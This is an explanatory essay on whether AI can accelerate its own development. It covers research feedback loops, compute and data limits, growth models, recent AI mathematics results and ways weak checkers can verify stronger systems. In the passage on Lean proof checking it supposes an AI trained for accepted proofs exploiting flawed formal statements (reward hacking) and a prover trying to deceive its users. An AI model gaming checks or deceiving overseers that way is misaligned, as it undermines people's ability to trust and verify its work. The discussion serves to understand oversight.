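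For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, when studies had not yet found a clear benefit from AI in engineering. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The researchers conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining over this period, and they say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

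The comparison is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. If the return to research were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and 9% would exceed it. Averaging over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity had risen from twice to four times its original level over the last four points, each of those points would have corresponded to a 19% gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. But the gain for the laboratory as a whole was probably smaller than the gain staff reported in their own work, which would lower the 9% estimate.

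Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the comparison of 9% with 15% implies less than twice as strong. Yet Naam illustrates his estimate with a chart linked to a model from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and his co-authors belong.

Different inputs to the same model can produce a gap of that size. The 9% comes from the highest productivity estimate. In METR's May survey, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Spread over the same 16 points, that gain is only 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

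Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the effect without asking anyone about productivity. Older research on the trade-off between a better model and more computing power implies that one extra index point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI labour. But AI labour is only part of research, so they multiply this by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. No company publishes that share. If it were 10%, one more point would raise research effort by 1.5% to 3%, and the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. This matches Naam's range, though he may not have used these figures.

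Neither method is reliable, because people tend to misjudge how much AI helps them and the budget method assumes that companies already divide their spending optimally. The share may also be changing very fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. But even a large share might not be enough to reach the threshold. At the upper figure of 30% more labour per point, running AI would have to take up about half the research budget, and at the lower figure even the whole budget would fall just short.

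Both estimates also cover only a single company, and the loop may extend further. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives the development process and divided by how much harder the next improvement has become. Above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 it dies away. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also picks up gains from the other at a strength of 0.4, through published papers or staff who change jobs. The reproduction number for the pair is then 1.1, so a small gain grows across the pair even though it would die away in either laboratory alone.

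In Burtsev's model, fast progress is poor evidence that the loop has crossed the threshold of 1. A laboratory with enough money and staff can move quickly while the number is below 1, and its progress may look no different just after the number passes 1. METR's measurements at Anthropic therefore cannot show whether the loop has crossed the threshold unless someone also measures how quickly the research is getting harder.

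### Computing power for experiments

The simple condition on r assumes that research needs only researchers. But AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If AI made the workforce a thousand times larger and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers would have no computing power to test their ideas.

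Another estimate they cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. For a rough calculation, suppose that labour also has a weight of a third in producing progress, with computing power accounting for the rest. Doubling the labour alone then multiplies research effort by 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. That weighting cuts λ to a third of its value, so an r of 1.5 becomes 0.5 and the loop that accelerated in the table fizzles out.

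The weights would change, however, if more thinking could replace some of the experiments. A larger workforce might choose its tests more carefully, or learn to predict from small models what will happen in large ones. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, both co-authors of Cunningham's, tried to measure how far labour can replace experimental computing power and got two conflicting estimates. Labour appeared to be a good substitute when they looked at the total computing power available for experiments, but not when they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if that assumption holds.

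More efficient software may not let a laboratory with a fixed number of chips run more useful experiments. It reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also makes the main training runs more powerful. If a useful experiment has to be a certain fraction of the size of a frontier run, the laboratory can run no more of them than before. Whether useful experiments have to be that large is unknown. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but may learn little from small experiments about what works at the frontier.

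Some software improvements may also help only on large computers. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that efficiency had improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals computing power multiplied by either efficiency or computing power, whichever is smaller. If computing power is 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing without more computing power. Laboratories may have found improvements of this kind because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for others. If so, a laboratory that could not get more chips might find improvements that don't need them.

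In reality, the number of chips is still growing. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which AI companies use to buy more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues think this economic loop is clearly already at work, and that in principle it could keep AI progress accelerating even if the software loop alone could not. It is slower than the software loop because it requires building factories and data centres, and people can block their construction. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

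Sceptics see the same spending as a weakness. Naam argues, in Noahpinion's summary, that diminishing returns will force companies to spend exponentially more on computing power to keep accelerating. Total world output limits how much they can spend. If AI companies approach that limit before AI makes the economy grow much faster, growth in the supply of chips will slow and the software loop will have to run on the chips available.

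### Data and answers that are easy to check

Models also need training data. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. Human experts can write more examples, but they may have little to teach a system that is better than they are.

Developers increasingly let models produce their own training material. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this works best where checking an answer is easier than finding one. An AI system can generate many math problems with solutions, discard the solutions that fail the check, and keep the rest to train the next model. Much of AI research suits this method, since an agent can often check a change by running it, as in autoresearch. But in biology, an experiment may take weeks and give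 an ambiguous answer.

Researchers disagree about how much of AI's past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most improvements in algorithms were really improvements in data, and another analysis, which found that most improvements let models get more out of the data they had. If Millidge is right, the self-improvement loop depends on whether AI can produce good data as readily as good code. Developers may benefit only once from filtering bad text out of a training set, while AI could perhaps keep designing new training tasks for a long time.

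A loop that runs on checkable tasks could make AI much better at those tasks but little better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. They think progress in coding and mathematics could plausibly accelerate while progress on messier work stays slow.

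The narrow loop could also stall by itself. Suppose that training a model has two parts, each using half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient would cut the total computing power needed to 55% of what it was, and making it a hundred times as efficient would cut the total to 50.5%. However efficient that part becomes, overall efficiency cannot double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause "growth spurts" of this kind, which end unless it learns to help with the remaining part as well. The easiest parts to automate are probably those where a test takes little computing power, such as making a finished model run faster. Testing a new model design, by contrast, can take a large training run.

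The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about AI's prospects in research. According to Noahpinion, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI went from useless to superb within a few years, because both reward persistently collecting easy gains. The comparison is strongest for improvements that an agent can test in minutes. It is weaker for those that need a large experiment, since checking a proof doesn't require a data centre. Progress on one kind of improvement could still help with the other. A system trying only to raise a benchmark score might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help almost everywhere.

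Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues more generally that although AI will become central to its own development, losses and repetition will increase as companies put more agents on a problem, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. In Burtsev's terms, a shrinking fraction of each gain would carry over to the next system. A loop with losses can still amplify itself if what carries over outweighs the added difficulty, so the argument depends on how large the losses become.

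### Waiting for the next model

A large training run can take three months or more. In the projection by Chan and colleagues, the third doubling of efficiency takes less time than that, and once progress is ten times as fast, efficiency doubles every two weeks. To keep up that pace, either each new model would have to bring several doublings at once, or most of the improvement would have to happen between training runs.

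Some self-improvement could happen without waiting for a long training run, because developers can keep improving a model after its initial training, and better training methods shorten the run needed to reach a given level. But Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how far these methods can go, and there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back self-improvement.

Burtsev shows that a fixed delay limits how fast even a strong loop can grow. Even when research is very fast, the effect of a small extra gain can multiply by no more than the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5, it could grow about fivefold in a year if each cycle takes three months, or about 130-fold if each takes one month. More researchers or chips would bring a laboratory closer to this maximum, but only a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number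 would raise it. The reproduction number is also likely to fall as a line of research runs out of good ideas, which can end self-amplifying progress until someone finds a new approach.

### Can growth reach infinity?

When AI supplies the labour in Jones's equation, any r above 1 eventually produces singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. With the numbers that Chan and colleagues use, growth would reach infinity after about 19 months, two months after progress became ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this kind of growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally, since physical limits or something else would prevent it.

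He also shows that the result depends on a hidden assumption. The equation treats improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next one. A real loop has a generation time, the time it takes to go from an improved system to the next system that it helps build. Ord proves that, when growth happens in such steps, it is singular only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times must shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite length of time.
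- The gains, added together over all the generations, must have no upper limit.

Capability can grow without limit in a finite time even if each generation adds only one unit, as long as infinitely many generations fit into that time. If they don't fit, capability stays finite at any given date, however large the finite gain per generation, because only finitely many generations can happen before then.

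The condition on time is strict. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The generations become arbitrarily short, but their total length grows without limit, passing four years after 31 generations and ten years after about 12,000. If the generation times shrink slightly faster, with the nth one taking 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many generations take just over a century in total.

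Ord illustrates singular growth with a model from Solomonoff's 1985 paper. In the model, AIs that do research speed up the computers they run on, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, the speed becomes infinite after four. Chalmers quotes this calculation from Yudkowsky.

Now suppose no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because researchers have to wait for a factory or a training run.

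| Doublings completed | Computing speed | Year reached without a minimum | Year reached with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4× | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8× | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16× | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32× | 3.875 | 4 |
| 6 | 64× | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 1,024× | 3.996 | 5.25 |

The two versions are identical for almost four years. After that, the one with a minimum doubles its speed four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase. That is very fast, but the growth is exponential and never becomes infinite. Someone who measured progress only during the first three and a half years could not tell which version they were in. Ord draws the same lesson for real measurements and suggests that governments could require frontier laboratories to report their generation times.

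Growth becomes exponential in this example because each generation brings the same doubling. If the gain per generation also kept increasing, growth would stay faster than exponential but still be finite at every date. The standard equation leaves out this middle category, which Ord thinks is much more likely than singular growth.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. When the system stops making mistakes at a certain kind of task, that time becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen to 100%. The system could still be slow at that task or bad at everything else.

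Ord finds it plausible that progress would go through several phases. At first, people would do the research, and progress would be exponential at a human pace. As AI took over, the generation time would fall and growth would speed up. Once the generation time could fall no further, progress would be exponential again at a much higher rate, until it approached some ceiling and levelled off. Progress could be dangerous even without singular growth. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring as much progress as people alone would have made in a decade.

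## What could people discover and build with such systems?

If AI made AI research ten times as fast, most people would notice only if other research and engineering sped up too. Faster research can bring forward results that people would have reached anyway, such as a cheaper battery ten years early. It can also produce results that people might never have reached, because the idea is too strange or the search too long. The two are hard to tell apart because nobody knows what people would have found without AI. The best signs of the second kind are that experts had failed to solve the problem for decades, or that the answer contradicts what nearly all of them believed.

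### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue mainly for the first effect. They expect AI to produce within ten years the technology that people would otherwise have had by about 2125. To convey the pace, they compress the past century into ten years, so that the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925 and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929.

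Their argument uses a quantity they call AI research effort, the number of human researchers it would take to match what all AI systems contribute to research. It goes as follows:

1. AI research effort is on course to grow at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running AI grows 2.5-fold and the efficiency of the models tenfold. Human research effort grows about 4% a year.
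2. AI research effort will probably match human effort within two decades, and perhaps within one.
3. From then on, total effort grows at roughly the AI rate. Even if training runs stop getting larger and AI does not speed up its own software, effort still grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold in a decade.
4. A century of progress in a decade requires total effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade.
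5. Experiments and equipment will hold research back, so the requirement should be higher, perhaps 10,000-fold. That is still far below 10 million.

The fourth step needs such a large number because ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, they found that research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

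A halving every 13 years limits how much progress extra researchers can make. The table shows what happens if the research workforce jumps in size once and then stays constant, assuming the additional researchers never duplicate each other's work. A "year of progress" is what people achieve in a year now.

| Workforce multiplied by | Years of progress in the first decade |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 8 |
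| 10 | 35 |
| 100 | 75 |
| 390 | 100 |

Ten times as many researchers would at first make progress ten times as fast, but they would also use up the easier ideas ten times as fast. After about 17 years, their progress would have slowed to today's pace and would still be slowing.

If the workforce instead grows steadily through the decade, it must expand about 3,100-fold to fit in a century of progress at the same rate of decline. With heavy crowding, where twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast, the figure is about 80,000. Both are well above MacAskill and Moorhouse's 600 but far below 10 million. Chan and colleagues similarly write that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated AI workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

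So the argument can hold even if its growth rates are far off. Its weakest step is the last one, which accounts for the need for experiments by multiplying the required thinking by about ten. If a project is waiting for a crop to grow or a patient to recover, even a million times as much thinking will not end the wait. We can't determine from the historical data how much this matters. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so their count of "researchers" includes spending on laboratories and equipment. Nobody has data on what happens when thinking grows a thousandfold without a matching growth in laboratories.

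### What AI has found in mathematics

Mathematics should be the easiest case for MacAskill and Moorhouse, since it requires almost nothing except thinking. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) built a controlled test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 conjectures posed or studied by Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of open problems. All were unsolved in August 2026, and Bloom required that a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

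Each AI system got one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the first round, which tested five systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, cautions that writing proofs in Lean adds difficulty, so a system could find a proof and still fail.

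The test was soon out of date. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them by a single release from OpenAI.

As of 6 October, OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups that each address one problem. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported progress on roughly 9% of them. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the claims. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by searching through many cases. Most of the rest proved something general.

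Each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That estimate excludes failed attempts. If they cost the same as successful ones, the total cost per success was about eleven times as high, or $1,000 to $11,000. This would still be much cheaper than employing a mathematician for a year. It is also close enough to Epoch AI's $300 that money alone probably doesn't explain why the unreleased model did so much better than Astra.

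Much of the release has no formal proof. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports a lower figure of 127 problems, about 34%. A valid Lean proof establishes only the statement as written in Lean, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that those statements matched the original problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to an OpenAI representative, the company published about half of the results without full verification.

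Errors turned up within a day. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that one error had spread to three papers, and suspected that people would find more. OpenAI had been more careful with a smaller batch, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Staff had helped to write up the results and formalise the proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness.

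Mathematicians have mostly accepted that the achievement is real, but they criticise how OpenAI went about it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), though he also expects errors, perhaps serious ones, among the proofs without a Lean version. He wants OpenAI to publish the list of problems the model failed to solve. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI garbage that he would have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Even correct proofs may be hard for people to understand.

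The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that all the important points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. Mathematicians could previously exclude these zeros only from a region along the edge of a wider strip, and that region gets thinner further up the strip. The new manuscript gives a claimed proof that excludes them from a strip of constant width. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that it would be "an instant Fields Medal" if a person had done this. The result is one of the few that did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and people edited the text to make it readable.

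### Sooner, or not at all?

Some of these results seem to be ones that people would eventually have reached without AI. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. Hong Wang of New York University had won a Fields Medal in July for proving it in three dimensions, and OpenAI's proof would cover any number of dimensions. After that breakthrough in three dimensions, people might well have proved the general result themselves, though possibly decades later.

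The same announcement included a better candidate for a result that people would have missed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about puzzles that require setting many true-or-false switches to satisfy a long list of conditions. It states that the work needed to solve the hardest ones must grow exponentially with the number of switches. Most computer scientists believed this, and much other research builds on it. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c'è anche Kakeya* describes the claimed disproof, an algorithm that counts all the solutions to such a puzzle in less than exponential time. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, are among those examining the disproof. Few researchers would have spent years looking for an algorithm they thought couldn't exist, but having a model try takes little of their time.

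The claim still calls for caution. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists it among AI's recent feats but calls it a "candidate" refutation. Outsiders are even less able to judge a third result from the same day, a 1,147-page proof that the equations behind particle physics are mathematically sound. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI is withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

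OpenAI's model may have posed some of the October problems itself. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suggested this to *Scientific American* because certain questions were so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI is also changing which results people look for.

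Little of this is useful outside mathematics yet. One manuscript claims a method for multiplying large square grids of numbers in which the number of arithmetic steps grows as the grid's width to the power 2.25, compared with 3 for the method taught in school. Neural networks rely on this operation, so a practical version could help improve AI itself. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), relays an assessment that nobody has found a case where the method is faster. The growth rate describes enormous grids, and at any size people use, the fixed overheads can outweigh the savings.

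Discoveries like these could become common even if AI models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. In September, OpenAI's model solved a version of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, estimated that the computing cost about $15 million, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). If costs fall fourfold each year, the same attempt would cost under $4,000 in six years.

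Buckmaster and Alpöge also alleged that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. If they are right, the model finished work that people had started, and it saved much less time than the age of the problem suggests.

### Protein structures by the million

AI can also help people discover more by producing results in large volume, as it has in biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it has predicted more than 200 million structures, which in some ways would have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. People would never have found all of those shapes themselves, though in principle they could have found any one of them. AlphaFold could do this because the task was narrow and biologists had already measured many structures for it to learn from.

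### Why fields with fast checks move first

A system that is right 9% of the time can be good enough in mathematics if checking its answers takes little effort. A laboratory can try about eleven problems for every success, discard the failures and lose only some computing time. If each check is a year-long experiment, the same success rate requires about eleven years of laboratory time per success, and a model that produces ideas faster only lengthens the queue of untested ideas.

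Answers in mathematics and programming are easier to check than answers in, say, ecology. The checks also supply training data, so models get better at these subjects more quickly. Easy checking also lets people make more use of a model that is still often wrong.

The advantage shrinks when checking is not automatic. Experts have to read the manuscripts for the October results that lack a Lean proof, some of them more than a hundred pages long. The model solved those problems in weeks, but according to Hindustan Times' October report, mathematicians will probably need years to work out exactly what it achieved.

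MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect progress to be fastest in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower in particle physics and drug development. They argue that the slower fields need not prevent rapid progress overall, because the overall rate is an average across fields, not the speed of the slowest one.

That is correct as arithmetic, but the answer depends on what goes into the average. If half of all technology can only go twice as fast, the other half must go 18 times as fast to bring the average up to ten. A decade with several centuries' worth of mathematics and twenty years' worth of medicine could then count as a century of progress. But it would not resemble the last century, which brought penicillin, jet aircraft and high-yield crops. People had to test all of these in the physical world, on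 patients, in the air and in fields.

### If a fifth of the work cannot go faster

Suppose a project takes ten years, two of which go to trials or construction that nothing can shorten. If AI did the other eight years' work instantly, the project would still take two years. It would be five times as fast, and further improvements in AI could not make it any faster.

Computer scientists know this rule as Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the time is fixed and the rest goes s times as fast, then:

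overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

| Share of time that is fixed | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a fifth of a project's time is fixed, making the thinking ten times as fast speeds up the whole project 3.6 times, out of a possible five. Another tenfold increase adds only 1.2. Doing a century's work in a decade would require the fixed share of a typical project's time to be less than a tenth. Chan and colleagues also describe delays unrelated to experiments, such as setting up supply chains for specialised materials and complying with regulation. They conclude that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress very much.

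The limit applies only to how long one project takes. With enough laboratories, a thousand two-year projects can run side by side, and the number of discoveries per year could then rise far more than fivefold. But some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Biologists could not edit genes before they knew what genes were made of. If each of ten discoveries depends on the one before it and requires two years of experiments, the series takes at least twenty years, however many laboratories there are.

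### Can better theory replace trials?

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the need for physical experiments is less of a fixed limit than it seems. Researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of thinking on planning the most informative experiments, analyse every result in much more detail, and reuse old data. In some fields they could replace physical experiments with simulations, for example of how a drug spreads through and leaves the body.

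Even if an AI system could design drugs instantly, they would still need to be tested on people. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes four years to find a promising drug and eight years to test it. Instant design would cut the total from twelve years to eight, making drug development only 1.5 times as fast.

Suppose that AI could also predict much better which drugs will work, so that half of them pass trials instead of a tenth. Each success would then require two sets of trials on average instead of ten. The same hospitals and volunteers could deliver five times as many new drugs, and companies would waste far less money on failures. Patients could benefit greatly, but each drug would still take eight years to test.

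Cutting those eight years is harder, because researchers spend some of that time waiting to see what happens to patients. To test whether a drug prevents strokes over five years, they have to follow patients for about five years. They can save time by measuring something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, as long as it reliably predicts strokes. AI might discover many more of these early signs. Researchers would still have to check at least once that each sign predicts the outcome, which takes a long study unless old records already contain the necessary data. Later trials could then use the sign.

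To replace drug trials altogether, a simulation would have to predict rare side effects in people of different ages with different illnesses. Most of the data to build it would come from the trials it is meant to replace. Drug development might therefore speed up gradually, as each round of trials improves the predictions for the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim no more than this for medicine, and they name human drug trials as an example of research that is hard to speed up.

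### Factories that build factories

Much of the delay in construction, unlike in trials, comes from a shortage of workers and machines, and AI could help make more machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion", in which robots extract materials, assemble more robots, and build new factories and power plants. Human labour would no longer limit production, so industry could keep doubling in size. The same robots could run experiments day and night, which would relieve part of the bottleneck in science.

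MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to begin slowly. In 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Better AI could fix much of that, since controlling a robot is largely a software problem, but the robots also have to become cheap. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while total installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. The price fell about 27% each time capacity doubled. If robots followed the same curve, making them ten times cheaper would mean producing about 150 times as many as people had ever made before, and the first of those would have to come from existing factories.

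## Would people understand what the machines discover?

If an AI system designs a better battery and the battery passes every test, a factory can manufacture it even if nobody knows why it works. Having a working result is different from knowing that a claim is true, and both are different from understanding why it is true.

The history of the four-colour theorem shows the difference between having a rule that works, knowing that it is true, and understanding why. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Francis Guthrie suggested this in 1852, and it worked on every map people tried. Mathematicians later accepted a short, convincing proof by Alfred Kempe for eleven years before it turned out to be wrong. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the infinitely many possible maps to fewer than 2,000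 arrangements of countries, and a computer checked them all. In 2005 Georges Gonthier had a computer check the entire argument. Mathematicians now know that the theorem is true and understand the strategy of the proof, but the proof relies on a long list of cases, and nobody has found a short reason why four colours are enough.

Understanding why a result holds also matters outside mathematics. Someone who only knows that a battery passed its tests has to test it again for each new use, while someone who understands why it works may be able to predict that it will fail in the cold.

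### What a proof checker guarantees

In mathematics, a machine can show people that a theorem is true without helping them understand why. Many recent AI proofs were written in Lean, a language that relies on a small program called the kernel to check them. The kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. Checking a step is about as hard as checking that a chess move is legal, even when finding the proof took great insight. A simple program can therefore check the proofs of a system far more intelligent than its users, even if that system is trying to deceive them.

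People still have to trust that the kernel has no bugs and that the proof adds no axioms. They can reduce the risk from bugs by checking the proof with a second kernel that someone else wrote, and they can use Lean to list the axioms the proof uses.

They also have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. Lean's basic whole numbers start at 0, and any subtraction that would go below 0 gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who overlooked this convention could get a valid proof that two different whole numbers can have a difference of zero. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, any claim about all numbers that are both even and odd is true, because there are no such numbers. Mistakes like these are much harder to see in a statement that rests on pages of definitions than in a single line. An AI system trained to produce accepted proofs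 could also learn to exploit such mistakes, a form of reward hacking.

Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof, which might be a thousand times as long. But it takes someone who knows the subject, and mathematicians still had to check the statements of the formal proofs among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

### Testing a claim with random questions

Some proofs would be too long even for a computer to read. In an interactive proof, a weak checker instead asks a stronger "prover" randomly chosen questions, so that the prover cannot prepare consistent false answers.

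Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether he swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, the friend can always tell, but if they don't, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 right answers, the man is almost certain that the balls differ, but he has learned nothing about what red and green look like.

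The same idea works for claims about numbers. Take a puzzle with two switches, x and y, each set to 0 or 1, and the condition that at least one is 1. The formula x + y − xy equals 1 for every setting that meets the condition and 0 for the one that does not. Its values over all four settings add up to 3, the number of solutions. Suppose the prover claims that there are 4.

1. The checker asks for a formula in x that gives the total over both values of y. The true formula is x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3.
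2. The true formula would expose the false claim, so the prover has to send a different straight line whose two values add up to 4, such as 2x + 1.
3. The checker picks a random whole number from 0 to 999, say 7, and uses it as x. No switch has a setting of 7, but the arithmetic still works.
4. The prover's line gives 15. The checker works out the total from the original formula, which gives 7 for y = 0 and 1 for y = 1. The total is 8, so the prover's claim is false.

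Two different straight lines cross at most once, so no more than one of the thousand numbers could have let the false claim through.

The checker could have tried all four settings of two switches, but 100 switches have about 10^30 settings, and even the total in step 4 would take too long to work out. So the checker asks the prover to justify that total in the same way, using the second switch, and picks another random number. After 100 rounds, the checker only has to calculate a single value of the original formula. Puzzles with more conditions produce curves instead of straight lines. Curves can cross more often, so the checker picks from a larger range of numbers.

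Building on this technique, the computer scientist Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that IP = PSPACE, meaning that two sets of yes-or-no questions are the same. IP contains the questions that an interactive proof can settle for a checker with limited time, with only a small chance of error. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with limited memory, however long it takes. In both cases, "limited" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One question in PSPACE is whether a given player can force a win from a particular position in the game Hex, on a board of any size. Working this out alone could take the checker longer than the age of the universe, but the checker could test a prover's answer quickly.

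The theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power. A real AI system might reach the right answer by good judgement and still be unable to answer the checker's questions. The method also works only for questions that can be stated exactly in mathematics. "Is this drug safe enough?" and "Is this a good explanation of the French Revolution?" can't be turned into a formula in which the checker can set x to 7. The same is true of many claims that people would need to check when overseeing AI research.

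### Could some truths be beyond any human mind?

Even with a perfect way to check discoveries, people might not be able to understand everything that is true. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that they probably can't. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that theory. Armadillos can't understand elementary arithmetic, and monkeys presumably can't grasp the concept of an electron. Human minds also evolved, and McGinn sees no reason why they should be an exception. People might recognise that something needs explaining and still have no way to reach the explanation.

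His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. McGinn is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he argues that people cannot form a concept of that property:

1. Looking inward shows people their experiences, but not how those experiences depend on the brain.
2. Looking at the brain shows them only things with shapes and positions, and no arrangement of such things seems to explain an experience.
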